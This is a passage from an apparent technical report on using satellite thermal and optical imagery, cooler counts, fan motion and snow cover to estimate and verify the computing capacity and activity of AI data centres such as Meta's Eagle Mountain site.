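| Infrared wavelengths | 10.6–12.5 µm | 3.7–5 µm |
| Usual time of pass | Mid-morning | Near noon and midnight |
| Time between passes | 16 days, or 8 with its twin, Landsat 9 | Half a day at best |
| Cost | Free | Commercial |

A chiller 12 m long, 2.5 m wide and 20 °C hotter than its surroundings would raise the average temperature of a Landsat pixel by 0.06 °C. Fifty such chillers in one pixel would raise it by 3 °C. Landsat can therefore show a large cooling yard as a warm patch, but it can't show which units are running. In a HotSat-2 image, the same chiller would be three or four pixels long.

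Because of the wavelengths it uses, HotSat-2 is probably better at showing that one chiller is hotter than its neighbour than at measuring how hot either one is. Teague and colleagues explain that satellites measure sea temperature by comparing two channels, near 11 and 12 µm, to correct for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 works at shorter wavelengths, where reflected sunlight also affects daytime images.

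HotSat-2 is also poorly suited to searching for unknown sites. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering Texas would take more than 43,000 images. An inspector would normally need to get a location from power records, permits or ordinary photographs first.

HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) dates the start of regular commercial service to 29 June. SatVu eventually wants to offer up to 20 visits a day with ten satellites, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. It planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026, but there seem to be no reports of a launch yet. *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (Kuthunur, 2026) describes a startup with similar plans,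 aimed at urban heat, crops and wildfires.

SatVu's first images from HotSat-2 suggest that the satellite can show when a facility starts operating. *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) reports that the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The release also says a night image shows an Australian gas plant running at 50% of capacity, but it doesn't explain how SatVu arrived at that figure. Telling a hot plant from a cold one is much easier than estimating the percentage of capacity in use. An AI data centre's coolers could be harder to interpret than a refinery because their surfaces are closer to air temperature.

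### Counting coolers at Eagle Mountain

Researchers can use ordinary photographs to estimate how much heat the visible equipment was built to remove, without having to convert temperature into power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that large cooling systems are hard to hide and make big data centres easier to find.

The analyst first has to establish that a building is a data centre. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse.

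Next, the analyst identifies the type of cooler and counts the units and their fans. Cooling towers usually have a few large fans each, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Counting the small fans takes images with a resolution of about 30 cm or better. Epoch estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model based on specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates

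IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The site's total power is its IT power multiplied by its PUE at peak load.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on Epoch's model of cooling capacity. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives the towers a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by a standard industry conversion.

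Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, last updated on 7 August 2026, estimates the IT power of Meta's site at 133 MW. The estimate draws on satellite images, the cooling model, regulatory filings and chip availability. The site uses dry coolers and has two operating buildings. It is separate from a QTS data centre under construction in the same town.

Epoch believes the chips are Nvidia B300s. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, lists 59,906 of them, or one for every 2.2 kW of IT power. At 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second each, together they could do 3.0 × 10^20 per second, about as many as 151,000 H100s. In 100 days at full speed, they would do 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The site could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just under four days.

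### How wrong the estimate could be

Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If that applies to Eagle Mountain, the likely range is 95 to 186 MW. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that cooling capacity can differ from the model's prediction by up to a factor of two, depending on operating conditions. Epoch hasn't found errors that large in practice, but it tuned and checked the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

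The chip type is another source of error. If the same 133 MW supplied H100 servers, it would power only about 92,000 chips, and the site's computing capacity would be 40% lower.

Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it treated air-cooled equipment as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious outdoor fans, although a single one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

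Cooling equipment shows a site's capacity but not how much of it the operator uses. In its overview of 99 AI data centres, Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity. At Eagle Mountain, that would be 80 to 106 MW of IT power. Globaia's copy of the data describes a building in Melbourne whose 53 chillers are more than enough for the 18,400 chips its owner announced.

An inspector can therefore use a cooler count to estimate the largest training run a site could support, but needs a generous margin. The inspector can't use a low count to rule out a large run without knowing that it includes all the cooling, because some may be indoors, or the site may send its heat into a river.

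### Moving fans and melted snow

Images from different dates can show whether the cooling is running. Epoch dates the start of land clearing at Eagle Mountain to October 2023. In September 2025, it found coloured motion artefacts on a few fans, while construction equipment was still on site. It concluded that Meta was testing the buildings, and assumed that they began operating 90 days later. In early May 2026, many fans had the artefacts and there were cars at the entrances. Epoch called this strong evidence that both buildings were operating.

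The colours probably appear because many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments. A still object lines up in all three images, but a fan spinning five times a second makes half a turn in a tenth of a second, so its blades leave coloured fringes.

Moving fans are weak evidence of how heavily a site is loaded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that analysts can't determine fan speed from these images. Running many fans slowly usually takes less electricity than running a few quickly, so a lightly loaded site may have most of its fans turning. A busy site may also need very little airflow on a cold day.

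Snow can also show which chillers are off. In December 2025, Epoch noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in China. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were probably idle while the others ran. The idle units might have been spares, so this doesn't prove that the chips they served were off.

Epoch also sometimes uses drones to record video and thermal images. A drone can get much closer than a satellite, but flying one over a site may require permission.

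An uncooperative operator could make an idle building look active by running its fans, which costs little compared with running the chips. Hiding 100 MW of heat is harder, because the operator would need to redesign the cooling or put the data centre beside another large source of heat. Smaller sites are easier to hide because they may occupy ordinary buildings without distinctive equipment, so the Federation of American Scientists' study concentrates on sites above 50–100 MW.

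Even a dedicated search misses many sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch prioritises the largest sites and data centres that opened in 2024 or later. A government with more images and staff could probably find more sites, but a site's absence from such a database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

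### Comparing announcements with images

Photographs are more reliable for checking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' study compared images of a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna.

In October 2024, Khazna announced that construction had begun and that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025. Images supported the construction start date. On 21 April 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations. In an image from 22 August, the visible metal framework still appears incomplete. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". In the April announcement, it also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

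The mismatch is evidence that the announcement was optimistic, not that computing was hidden. An inspector could use the same method to find a site that is running earlier than declared or has more cooling than its declared chips need.

Images can also reveal on-site generators. According to the study, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had permits for only 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Photographs don't show how much electricity the turbines have generated.

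Colossus also shows how wide the range of a power estimate from images can be. Epoch calculated that the site's power was between about 200 and 500 MW, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' study therefore treats such estimates as approximate and describes photographs as better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site. It leaves thermal imaging to future research.

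### Could repeated images reveal a daily rhythm?

A hot cooler or a moving fan doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or serving users. An inspector might therefore try repeated day and night images to check whether the heat follows users' waking hours. SatVu claims in its marketing that heat signatures change with workload, but no one seems to have published a test that used thermal satellites to measure how a data centre's heat varies over the day.

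HotSat-2 would be badly timed for such a test. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry for HotSat-2 gives an orbit that crosses the equator at noon, so the satellite passes near noon and midnight local time. In Li's reconstruction of Alibaba's fleet, power was lowest at around 6 a.m. and highest at around 5 p.m. If the load followed a smooth wave that peaked at 5 p.m., it would differ between noon and midnight by only about a quarter of the full swing. For Alibaba's 6% swing, that is about 1.6% of the load, and sunlight and air temperature would change surface temperatures far more.

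Adding satellites wouldn't solve the timing problem if they all crossed at noon and midnight. A useful test would need images taken at several times of day, local weather records, and metered data from sites with known workloads. It would also need a site with a steady load, so that researchers could separate the effects of weather from those of computing.

Comparing midnight images from weekdays and weekends might be easier. The sun would be down in all of them, and the inspector could look for the weekend drop seen in Alibaba's offline inference, although not every site running it would have one.

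Stoppages would be even harder to catch. Llama 3's training run lost less than 10% of its time, so most images taken at random times during a similar run would show it working normally. The equipment might also stay warm through a short stoppage, hiding the change. A single image of cool equipment could mean a failed training job, planned maintenance or low overnight demand for an online service.

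A fixed camera could avoid the timing problem by recording continuously. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) shows that repeated infrared images of a city skyline can reveal individual building vents switching on and off. It notes that these changes could feed into models of energy use if researchers train the models on consumption data. The project didn't study data centres, but a similar camera on a nearby hill or tower could record coolers all day. It would need a clear view of the equipment, and the inspector would still have to separate the effects of the weather from those of the computing load.
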